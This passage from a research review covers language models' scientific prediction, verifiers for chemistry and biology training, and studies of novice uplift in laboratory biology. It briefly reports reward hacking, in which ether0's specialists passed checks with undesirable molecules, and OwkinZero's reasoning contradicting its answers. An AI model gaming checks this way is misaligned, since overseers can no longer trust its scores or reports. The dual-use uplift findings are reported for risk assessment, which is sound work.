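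Agents often share the assumption that results rise or fall steadily with a condition such as temperature or concentration. When a group of experiments differed in a numerical condition, about a quarter of the agents' rankings followed that condition almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. The selection of tasks exaggerates this difference, because Tu and colleagues had removed many of the series in which a steady trend would have been correct. The assumption is reasonable when an agent knows nothing else, but it fails when two causes work against each other, as viscosity and polarity can in a battery solvent.

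### Judging what can be predicted

Tu and colleagues report no scores for human scientists, so their results don't show whether experts would find the experiments equally hard. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 405 questions from studies published after March 2025. Half the questions are in biology, a quarter in chemistry and a quarter in physics. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those in the Science Prediction Universe and had no web access.

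The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts in their own fields answered about 20%. Both figures are low partly because only 40% of the questions were multiple-choice. The rest required a number within an accepted range or a written prediction, which another model marked. With three or four options per question, a model that guessed on the multiple-choice questions and failed all the others would score about 10% to 13%, so the weakest models did little better than that. The experts got 8.8% right in chemistry, 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics.

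The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Before seeing the answers, experts and models rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whichever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no better at indicating when they were right.

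These figures also suggest how many of the outcomes could be reasoned out. If experts got at least 5% of every category right and averaged 20% overall, they gave the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions, since a larger share would have raised their average. Published studies probably contain fewer predictable outcomes than routine laboratory work, because researchers have less reason to run or publish an experiment when everyone expects the result.

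The models also did better on questions that the experts rated as feasible. Some experiments therefore seem easier to reason out than others, for both models and people, but the models failed to recognise which ones. Tu and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models. Across 63 reports in which agents predicted their own scores, the median prediction was 0.61 and the median score was 0.49. The predictions were barely correlated with the scores (0.13), so a scientist can't tell which predictions to rely on.

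Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts chosen by experts, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Nearly all the models did better when the background included facts they already knew than when it contained only new ones, which fits the finding that models often fail to recall relevant knowledge unprompted. But when models wrote their own background first, most became less accurate because they often chose irrelevant or misleading facts. Even with the experts' facts, the models failed to predict most outcomes correctly, so better recall is only a small part of what they needed.

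Neither benchmark isolates the effect of training on mathematics and code, because both compare finished models that also differ in size, pretraining data and many other respects. The closest evidence is a correlation of 0.46 between the models' scores on SciPredict and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. If the relationship is linear, Humanity's Last Exam scores account for about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict scores among these 15 models (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Knowledge of particular experiments could explain much of the rest, and any training that improves a model in general could produce the same correlation.

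### When a model can run experiments

An agent that can't derive a fact might still discover it by choosing and running its own experiments. Duan, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025), using simulations, which return results far faster and more cheaply than a laboratory. They took published mathematical models of biological systems, such as chains of reactions in a cell, and removed the reactions. The agent saw a list of substances under meaningless four-character names and had to work out how they react with one another.

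The agent could infer almost nothing from the names. To learn more, it could change the starting amount of a substance, receive the resulting concentrations over time and analyse them in Python. After at most 20 rounds, it had to submit a complete set of reactions. Duan and colleagues tested six models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 137 systems, each with fewer than ten reactions.

All six models produced more accurate systems when they could run experiments than when they had to answer directly. Some of the gain may have come from the code tools, because Duan and colleagues removed both the tools and the experiments when they required direct answers. But the models could not have worked out which anonymous substance turns into which from code alone, so the data must account for much of the improvement. In the Science Prediction Universe, by contrast, additional reasoning gave the agents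 no new measurements of the experiments they were ranking.

Even with the data, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered on average 32% of the reactions, judged only by which substances each reaction consumes and produces. Errors also grew with the size of the system. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the error in predicted concentrations rose from about 0.1 for systems with two reactions to 0.55 for the largest.

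The agents almost never identified modifiers, such as enzymes, which change the speed of a reaction without being used up. An enzyme's concentration can stay flat throughout an experiment, so observation alone may not reveal its effect. The agent has to change the amount of enzyme, keep everything else the same and see whether the reaction's speed changes. The best recall for links between modifiers and other substances was below 9%, compared with 44% for links between the substances that a reaction consumes and produces.

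Many of the submitted systems also fitted the agent's own data better than new data. When Duan and colleagues slightly changed the starting concentrations, the errors rose for every model. The simulated laboratory made the task easier by reporting the concentration of every substance at many points in time, with no measurement error. Duan and colleagues did not test the agents on the noisy and incomplete results that a real laboratory produces.

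## Training directly on biology and chemistry with substitute verifiers

If developers can train a model directly on biology and chemistry, it matters much less whether practice on mathematics carries over. To do so, they need a way to score answers well enough for training, even if it is slower, more expensive, less reliable or easier to game than an automatic verifier. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in 28 disciplines, found that fields built on fieldwork or laboratory experiments have few ready-made training sets and tests. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with substitute verifiers, such as a second language model or stored laboratory results.

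### Marking answers against a reference

When an expert has written a reference answer, a language model can compare a response with it. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, the judging model receives the question, the reference answer and only the last step of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward can be that digit or the judge's probability of a match. Under the second option, an output of 1 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8, and an output of 0 with probability 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1.

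Su and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B on college-level questions from many subjects. The model answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 24.2% after training with a rule that looked for the reference answer in the response, and 30.3% after training with probabilities from a 72-billion-parameter judge. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 160,000 verdicts from the larger one gave a score of 31.2%. In separate runs, increasing the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions lowered the score from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule but raised it from 30.8% to 35.0% with the small judge.

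A judge of this kind gives full marks for a lucky answer because it isn't given the earlier reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter judge also graded the final test, so if it wrongly gave high marks to a style of answer in training, the same error would have raised the reported score too. The judge's close agreement with GPT-4o makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Yu and colleagues' method, RLPR, replaces the judge with probabilities from the model being trained. They remove the final answer from a response, insert the reference answer in its place, and use the average probability the model assigns to the reference's tokens as the reward. Suppose the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one line of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. Multiplying the probabilities would make the second reward five times the first (0.0315 against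 0.0063) because of a small difference in one token. Averaging them gives 0.54 and 0.55, which is a fairer comparison.

Some reference answers are easy to guess without reasoning, so Yu and colleagues subtract the average probability that the model assigns to the reference when it answers directly. If that average is 0.40, the rewards for the two responses are about 0.14 and 0.15. Negative results are set to zero.

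To test the method, people marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions. A rule-based check gave a correct response a higher reward than an incorrect one 61% of the time, where 50% is chance, and a model trained to judge responses did so 69% of the time. The probability reward did better than both, even when it came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The reward still depends on the probability the model already assigns to the answer. If the answer is a measurement that was not in the model's training data, sound reasoning may barely raise that probability, and the model learns little from the question. Reasoning that leaves several answers open could also earn a moderate reward.

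### Stored results in chemistry

Laboratories have already recorded the outcomes of millions of experiments, which developers can turn into questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, did this for ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions, written as short strings of text. They tried to use only molecules that chemists had actually made. The checks, however, test different things:

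| What decides the reward | Examples | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares or inspects structures | Translating a chemical name, matching a formula | 371,596 | 59% |
| A predictive model estimates the result | Making a molecule more soluble, planning a reaction | 183,229 | 29% |
| A recorded reaction | Predicting the main product | 61,205 | 10% |
| A recorded property, as a multiple-choice question | Scent, acidity | 15,849 | 3% |

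The shares use the sum of the task counts, which is slightly less than the stated total. Only about one problem in eight has a recorded reaction product or property as its answer. For most of the others, as in mathematics, a program can check the answer from the structure alone, for example by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule without anyone making it.

ether0 began as Mistral-Small-24B, a general-purpose model. Narayanan and colleagues first trained it on 14,021 shortened examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about chemistry. They kept examples with wrong answers, because R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks. They then trained seven specialists by reinforcement learning, combined the specialists' correct responses into one model by SFT, and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

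The finished model, ether0, beat general-purpose models from early 2025, two models built for chemistry or drug development, and four human contractors on every type of open-answer problem. The contractors could use drawing software but no reference works. On the multiple-choice questions, which cover most of the measured properties, ether0 scored 50.1%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's o1.

ether0 also learned from comparatively few reactions. After 46,000 training examples it predicted the main product correctly 70% of the time. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1% on the same test. When Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's smaller set, it never passed 30%. Part of this advantage probably comes from the chemistry that Mistral's model had already read, since the Molecular Transformer starts without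 any general pretraining.

Some of ether0's verifiers accept wrong answers. In one task, the model must identify a natural compound from its formula and some background on the organism that makes it. The verifier accepts any molecule with a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.7 to the correct one. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If two molecules have 40 and 42 features and share 35, their similarity is 35 ÷ 47, or 0.74, so the wrong molecule gets full credit. Narayanan and colleagues chose this tolerance because the question doesn't give enough information to determine a single answer.

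During reinforcement learning, the specialist models also exploited gaps in the rules, passing the checks on some open-ended tasks with molecules that contained undesirable fragments. Narayanan and colleagues removed those responses before combining the specialists, then added a bonus for better-quality molecules to keep the fragments from returning in the final stage. These fixes worked on a problem that chemists could recognise, but they would not catch a flaw that no one had noticed.

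### Stored results in biology

The biotechnology company Owkin built a comparable set of more than 300,000 multiple-choice questions for biology, using tumour measurements, drug experiments and databases of drug targets (Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues, 2025, *OwkinZero*). In most of them, the model chooses between two options, for example by picking which of two genes a drug would affect in a given type of cancer cell. A program checks the answer against the stored result.

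Only one of the four points available for each response depends on correctness. The other three reward the right layout and the choice of a valid option, so a wrong answer that meets both requirements gets three points. This does limited harm because GRPO compares responses to the same question. Once all ten responses meet both requirements, their scores differ only by correctness.

Bigaud and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on one dataset at a time and on a mixture of seven, keeping the eighth for testing. The table gives some of the results. "Specialist" means the model trained only on the dataset in that row.

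| Questions (% correct) | Qwen3-8B | Specialist | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene differs between regions of a tumour | 71.0 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| Which gene or pathway a drug disturbs | 70.5 | 94.5 | 99.2 |
| Which pathway an unseen drug changes most | 46.1 | 60.3 | 79.7 |
| Whether a gene is more active in tumour or healthy tissue | 45.5 | 52.7 | 61.6 |
| Which binding site suits a drug better (not in the mixture) | 70.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |

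These are a company's results for its own models on its own questions, and some of the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment. Accuracy above 99% is surprising because biological measurements are usually noisy. The specialist model trained on drug experiments scored 90.8% on the questions about tumour regions, well above the model trained on those questions, though that model had only 1,092 training questions.

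The model may have learned some real biology that applies to both sets of questions, or it may have learned a shortcut. Both sets contain questions about which of two genes changes, and some genes may be active enough to show a change in almost any experiment. A model could learn to pick those genes while ignoring the drug or the tumour. Keeping test questions separate from training questions prevents memorisation, but this shortcut would also work on new genes. Testing a simple program that always picks the more active gene would show how much of the model's score is possible without reasoning about the question.

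The written reasoning is another reason for doubt. In one response, the model argues that there is no direct evidence of a link between two genes, concludes that the answer is no, and then submits the other option. Bigaud and colleagues had a second model read only the reasoning and infer the answer. Models trained on the mixture were more accurate than the specialists, but their reasoning was often much less consistent with their answers. Exact-match rewards can't correct this, because they score only the final answer. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a similar case in medicine, where a model was 95% accurate but its logic was clinically incorrect 68% of the time.

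A large supply of stored results also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn. The task of judging true-or-false statements about genes in different cancers had 127,069 training examples, but the mixture-trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.4% and the one with 32 billion scored 50.8%. Bigaud and colleagues suggest that the questions may contain no usable signal, or that the model may lack the knowledge to answer them.

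### Prediction models as judges

Stored results work well for checking answers when a question has only a few possible ones, but they can't be used to check a newly designed molecule that no laboratory has measured. ether0's training therefore used a model called KDESol to estimate the solubility of redesigned molecules. For reaction planning, a program checked that the starting materials could be bought, and the Molecular Transformer predicted whether the proposed reaction would produce the target molecule.

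The second check relies on the Molecular Transformer, the same published model that predicted only 64.1% of products correctly on Narayanan and colleagues' test. Planning a reaction backwards is a different task, so that figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy here, but it shows how unreliable the model can be on unfamiliar chemistry. Because the reward depends on the model's prediction, a proposal that would fail in the lab can still receive full reward, and training will then favour similar proposals.

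Biologists have used the same approach. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *rbio1* (Istrate and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains a language model with biological "world models" as "soft verifiers", which give partial credit. For example, if a model of the cell predicts a 70% chance that switching off one gene changes another, an answer of "yes" could earn 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Using a world model as the verifier lets developers pose unlimited questions that no laboratory has tested.

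The language model can then learn the cell model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Fesser and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods* by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, which reports that deep-learning models did not yet beat simple linear baselines at predicting the effects of altering genes. A verifier that weak can still guide training usefully, but high rewards would be little evidence of accuracy on real cells. The binding-site questions in OwkinZero have the same limitation. A program called Fpocket computed the "correct" answers from protein structures, so the specialist's 87.0% measures how well it predicts Fpocket's output.

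### Questions mined from papers

Research papers report far more findings than any structured database holds. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 345,000 questions, mostly multiple-choice, from 77,700 papers in microbiology, genetics, computational biology and other fields. The reward again depends mainly on whether the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer.

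They built the set partly because existing biology questions cover the wrong subjects. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, labels papers by topic, and Hsu and colleagues compared its labels for 2020 to 2024 with those that a trained classifier gave to questions in three existing sets:

| Topic | PubMed papers | TextbookReasoning | NaturalReasoning | Nemotron-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
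| Computational biology | 45.3% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Genetics | 36.2% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 34.7% |
| Molecular biology | 1.9% | 12.6% | 8.5% | 40.4% |
| Botany | 0.6% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Zoology | 0.3% | 11.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |

Hsu and colleagues measured the mismatch with the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets have the same mix of topics and 1 when they have none in common. The three sets scored 0.71, 0.55 and 0.48. The complete BioAlchemy collection scored 0.52, no better than the best of them, so writing questions from recent papers did not in itself produce the mix of topics found in recent biology. Hsu and colleagues then discarded questions on over-represented topics until the distance fell to 0.21, which left 126,700 questions. The classifier makes many mistakes (its F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, was 72.7%), and PubMed's labels may not reflect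 what biologists most need help with.

After reinforcement learning on about 150,000 questions, Qwen3-8B's average on five biology tests rose from 33.7% to 42.8%. The gains were uneven:

| Test (% correct) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Cloning scenarios | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| PubMedQA (findings of papers) | 69.0 | 68.3 |
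| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 42.6 | 62.1 |

The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, amounts to fewer than four of its 19 biology questions. Scores on SeqQA and the cloning scenarios started so low that some of the improvement may come from the model finishing its answers within the length limit. Another reasoning model in the comparison scored 5.3% on the GPQA biology questions, far below chance, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that it needed a higher length limit to reach an answer. Training on questions from research papers did not improve performance on PubMedQA.

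The evidence that matching topics helps is also weak. Training on 50,000 BioAlchemy questions gave an average score of 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for Nemotron-Science, which has only 29,000 biology questions and whose topics match much less closely. Without the 19 GPQA questions, Nemotron-Science leads by 37.0% to 36.0%.

A question mined from a paper can mislead in ways that a stored measurement can't. If the paper is wrong, or the model that wrote the question misread it, exact matching rewards a wrong answer. The other options may also be so implausible that a reader could eliminate them and get the right answer without knowing any biology.

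### Expert rubrics and live laboratories

Many useful scientific answers can't be checked against a single reference answer. A rubric breaks such an answer into parts that a judging model can mark one at a time. For advice on a failed cell culture, an expert might assign two points for a plausible cause, three for a control experiment that would distinguish it from other causes, and two for saying which result would rule it out. A response that meets the first two criteria earns five points out of seven, without anyone repeating the culture. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026, cited by Fesser and colleagues) apply a related idea to experimental protocols, basing the reward on a protocol's structured components.

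The rubric ties the judge to an expert's priorities, which makes it more specific than the general reward model that seemed to raise GPQA scores after training on chat. But a model can learn to include a control because controls earn points, without choosing one that would work. The judge may also favor a confident tone, which would be a problem in experimental science, where a doubt is often the most useful part of the advice. When Bigaud and colleagues had language models compare pairs of reasoning traces, the judges seemed to prefer assertive ones, with no "maybe" or "perhaps", despite carefully written instructions.

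A live laboratory avoids these problems by testing the answer itself. If all the responses to a question choose from the same few options, one experiment is enough to grade them all, and the laboratory can run it years in advance. But when each response proposes a different molecule or procedure, each needs its own experiment, which is impractical at the scale of most training runs.

For this reason, ether0 and OwkinZero learned from experiments completed before training began. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, supplied drug-response measurements to Owkin but did not test the model's answers as it produced them. Laboratory results can also help a model without being used to train it, much as simulated results did in the tests by Duan and colleagues. This requires far fewer experiments, but the model doesn't keep any improvement after the project ends.

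The substitutes lack different properties of an automatic verifier:

| Substitute | Speed | Cost | Reliability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model with a reference | Seconds | Moderate, since a second model reads every response | High if the reference is good | Moderate; bad reasoning goes unseen |
| Model's own probability of the reference | Seconds | Low | Limited by what the model already knows | Largely untested |
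| Stored experimental results | Instant | Low once the data exist | Good, within experimental error | Depends on the wrong options; shortcuts are common |
| Prediction model | Seconds | Low | Poor outside the data it learned from | Low |
| Questions mined from papers | Instant | Low once written | Varies with the paper and the question writer | Moderate |
| Expert rubric | Seconds | Expert time, then moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |
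| Live laboratory | Hours to weeks | High | Good, with repeats | High |

### Unseen species, diseases and drugs

A model trained on biology may still fail on biology that differs from its training data. Fesser and colleagues trained more than 100 models to measure this. They connected small language models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to existing models of DNA, gene activity and proteins, whose weights they left unchanged. The combined models had three tasks, each with a test on familiar material and a test on something held out:

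- tracing how a genetic variant leads to a disease, with unseen networks of molecular pathways held out;
- choosing the best of five possible drug targets for a disease and cell type, with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, held out;
- predicting a protein's function, with two species held out.

SFT on worked examples at first raised accuracy on unseen cases, then lowered it. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% after one pass through the examples to 90% after 16. On unseen pathways, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. In the drug-target experiments, accuracy on the held-out disease fell roughly 18 points from its peak.

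Reinforcement learning after SFT recovered some of the loss, raising accuracy on unseen pathways by about 5 points. For unseen species, it raised the larger Qwen model's protein function score by about 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. When Fesser and colleagues fixed the total at eight passes, one to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning for the rest usually worked best on held-out material. This mixed schedule reached about 78% on unseen pathways, compared with 71% for the smaller Qwen model after SFT alone. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed schedule, because a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of SFT. The pattern still agrees with the experiments on mathematics, where SFT also weakened models' other abilities more than reinforcement learning did.

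These results show some transfer within biology, but the held-out material may not have been entirely new. The protein model that supplied part of the input was trained on proteins from across much of evolution, so its training data may have included the two "unseen" species, even though the language model was not trained on them. Only one disease was held out, which is a small sample. Fesser and colleagues graded only final answers and acknowledge that they can't always distinguish biological reasoning from shortcuts.

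They did not hold out drugs or other perturbations (deliberate changes to a cell), but OwkinZero did. In its third row in the results above, the test drugs, cell lines and groups of pathways were all absent from training, and the mixture-trained model still improved from 46.1% to 79.7%. If shortcuts don't explain this improvement, it is the strongest sign in these experiments that training on stored results can carry over to new experiments.

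Transfer between different biological tasks was less consistent. *OwkinZero* reports in its abstract that specialists consistently outperformed the base model on unseen tasks. In the published scores, seven specialists were each tested on seven datasets they had not been trained on, giving 49 comparisons with the base model. The specialist did better in 29, worse in 19 and the same in one. Twelve of the 29 gains come from two datasets where the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining datasets show 17 gains and 18 losses. The mixture-trained model with 8 billion parameters also lost 14.5 points on the binding-site questions it had not been trained on. Bigaud and colleagues conclude in their discussion that biological reasoning is a combination of separate skills, which fits these results better than the claim in the abstract does.

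### What science data add to mathematics and code

On broad exams, most of the gain from training on science can also come from mathematics. Yu and colleagues tested several models that started from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training problems | Source of reward | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.4 | 45.3 | 63.0 |
| Mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Rules | 36.2 | 54.1 | 76.3 |
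| Other subjects | Rules | 36.2 | 55.1 | 76.5 |
| Other subjects (RLPR) | Model's own probability | 37.6 | 56.0 | 78.0 |

A model trained on mathematics gained about three-quarters as much as RLPR on GPQA Diamond and four-fifths as much on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Chance could account for the differences of 1.4 and 1.9 points. RLPR's training set left out mathematics, yet its MATH500 score rose slightly more than the mathematics-trained model's. On tests like these, training in either area seems to build much the same habits.

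On Owkin's eight datasets of questions drawn from laboratory data, DeepSeek-R1, which had far more practice in mathematics and code than most models, averaged 59.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model without that reasoning training, averaged 58.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Owkin's data averaged 76.8%. In chemistry, R1 failed more than 99% of the time on many tasks that ether0 learned to do. Some of the gains from training directly on biology and chemistry must come from learning how the questions were built and how to write molecules as text, but training on mathematics and code had not taught R1 those skills either.

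Fesser and colleagues also found that training models on general biology text before the other training usually improved performance, with the largest gains on held-out material. This stage needs no verifier, and it supplies vocabulary and facts rather than practice in reasoning.

ether0 provides the clearest evidence of what reasoning itself contributes. Narayanan and colleagues trained a second version on the same answers with the reasoning removed. Reasoning helped most when the model had to build a molecule with a given formula or set of chemical groups, which requires counting atoms and keeping track of constraints. It helped less with naming molecules and predicting reactions, and brought no clear benefit when the model had to make a molecule more or less soluble. ether0 learned its style of reasoning from R1 and learned where that style was useful from the chemistry problems, so R1's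 training on mathematics and code may explain part of the gains on the counting tasks.

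## Does better reasoning show up at the laboratory bench?

Researchers scored ether0, OwkinZero and the other models trained on science by their written answers. A working scientist also has to make an experiment succeed, which takes stated knowledge, judgement and manual skill. Stated knowledge is whatever a textbook or paper can put into words. Judgement means deciding whether a protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) suits the purpose, what to change in it, and what else each change will affect. Manual skill includes a steady hand and a trained eye that can spot when cells look unhealthy. Researchers often call this skill tacit knowledge because it is hard to explain.

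A model trained on text can acquire stated knowledge, and reasoning practice seems to help it recall that knowledge. It could also acquire some judgement. Practice on code might help it work out how a change affects the later steps of a protocol, because this resembles following a changed variable through a program. But deciding which of five faults is most likely depends on knowing how often each one occurs, which is hard to learn from text because scientists seldom publish their failures. A model without a body can't have manual skill, though it might help a person learn it.

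### Changes that scientists made to protocols

Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, built a direct test of judgement about protocols, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Scientists often adapt a published protocol to their own instruments, materials and aims, and Benchling's software records the changes its users make. The researchers, who all work for Benchling, compared 96 published protocols with the adapted versions and turned the differences into 149 tasks in nine areas of laboratory biology.

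In each task, a model receives a published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist would put it. It may search the web, and it writes one answer. The scientist's real change provides the basis for the rubric, so if changing one step forced the scientist to change a later one, a full answer has to cover both. At least two reviewers with a PhD and three or more years' experience checked each task, and only highly rated tasks stayed in the benchmark. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight and earns 0, 1 or 2 points:

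score = (sum of weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer earns 2, 1 and 0 points on them. Its score is (6 + 2 + 0) ÷ 12, or 67%.

Nine models attempted every task ten times at their highest reasoning settings. The table gives six of them:

| Model | Average score (%) | Best of ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
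| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Even the best of Claude Opus 5's ten answers loses about a quarter of the credit on average. The last column is an upper limit on what a scientist could get from ten attempts, because the best answer was chosen using the rubric and a scientist would have to choose without it.

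Formatting affects these scores, as it did in the experiments on transfer. GLM 5.2 formatted its answer badly in 12.1% of its attempts, and each of those scored zero. Its other attempts averaged about 42%.

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models, graded the tasks. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of them, it gave scores 5.7 points higher on average and raised its own by 10.6 points. Sivakumar and colleagues report no significant difference between the two graders, but their 95% confidence interval for the average shift is 3.8 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. The top five models finished in the same order under both graders, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

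A score of 59.2% doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5 is better or worse than a scientist, because no scientists took the test. The tasks are also harder than most everyday adjustments, because Sivakumar and colleagues selected them for difficulty. Nobody tried the models' advice in a laboratory. The rubric gives credit for matching a change that a scientist made, though a different change might have worked just as well.

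Only six of the tasks are mainly calculations, while 38 mainly ask the model to find problems in a plan, 35 to interpret a result and 29 to troubleshoot. After reading the failed answers, Sivakumar and colleagues judged that models were better at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion than at tasks that needed an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. Their reading was informal, but it fits the idea that reasoning carries over better than experience does.

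Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes models making mistakes such as taking a measurement at face value without considering the instrument's calibration, treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and missing small changes in physical technique that could ruin an experiment. Singhal, a co-founder of Benchling, argues that reinforcement learning on tasks made from real experiments could correct these mistakes. Benchling is developing such tasks and offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

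### Reasoning from text and working from data

In June 2026, OpenAI released a broader benchmark, which Liu, Ho and colleagues describe in *LifeSciBench*. Its 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists with industry experience, range from designing experiments to explaining results. Each task has its own rubric, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. More than half the tasks come with material that the model must examine, such as images, tables or data files.

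GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, averaged 57.6% and passed 36.1% of the tasks. The other four models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, passed between 13.0% and 25.7%. All five models failed the same 171 tasks on every attempt. OpenAI built both the benchmark and three of the five models. Newer general models have also appeared, including some that Sivakumar and colleagues tested.

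One comparison comes fairly close to separating reasoning from the handling of evidence. Some tasks give the model everything in the text of the question, while others require it to extract information from files or web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives these pass rates, along with those for two types of research work:

| Tasks (% passed) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
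| All | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| Text only | 29.9 | 45.1 |
| With files or web links | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Connecting laboratory findings to patients | 36.8 | 57.7 |
| Communicating science (nine tasks) | 56.3 | 71.1 |

GPT-Rosalind scores 15.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on text-only tasks but only 6.2 points higher on tasks that require examining files or links. This comparison is rough, because the tasks with files may be harder in other ways. On the rubric criteria, GPT-Rosalind leads by 8.6 points for explaining mechanisms and 7.9 for designing experiments, but only 0.1 for producing an exact construct, such as a finished DNA design. General scientific judgement can evidently improve without a similar gain in the precision that laboratory work often requires.

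GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of the tasks that require a numerical answer, although mathematics is the main subject developers use to train models to reason. OpenAI suggests the score is low because marking is stricter when an answer has to be exact. Another likely cause is that the model took the wrong number from a file or chose the wrong calculation, as agents did in the drug-discovery and outcome-prediction tests.

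Partial credit can also make a model look more useful than it would be in a laboratory, where missing one constraint can ruin an experiment. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that such answers might include plausible reasoning and relevant evidence but miss an essential constraint.

Like the outcome-prediction benchmarks, these two test only finished models, so they don't show how much of this judgement came from training on mathematics and code.

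### Novices on a computer and at the bench

Testing a model's advice with novices is demanding because they have little skill to make up for its mistakes. The results are also relevant to the weapons-risk thresholds that developers set for their models.

Models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best answers the models could give.

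The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar advantage in planning in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the group with models would have had a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

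Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether this kind of help carries over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

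The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in the laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which form a core sequence that models the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The people judging the results didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for individual tasks:

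| Task (% who succeeded) | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

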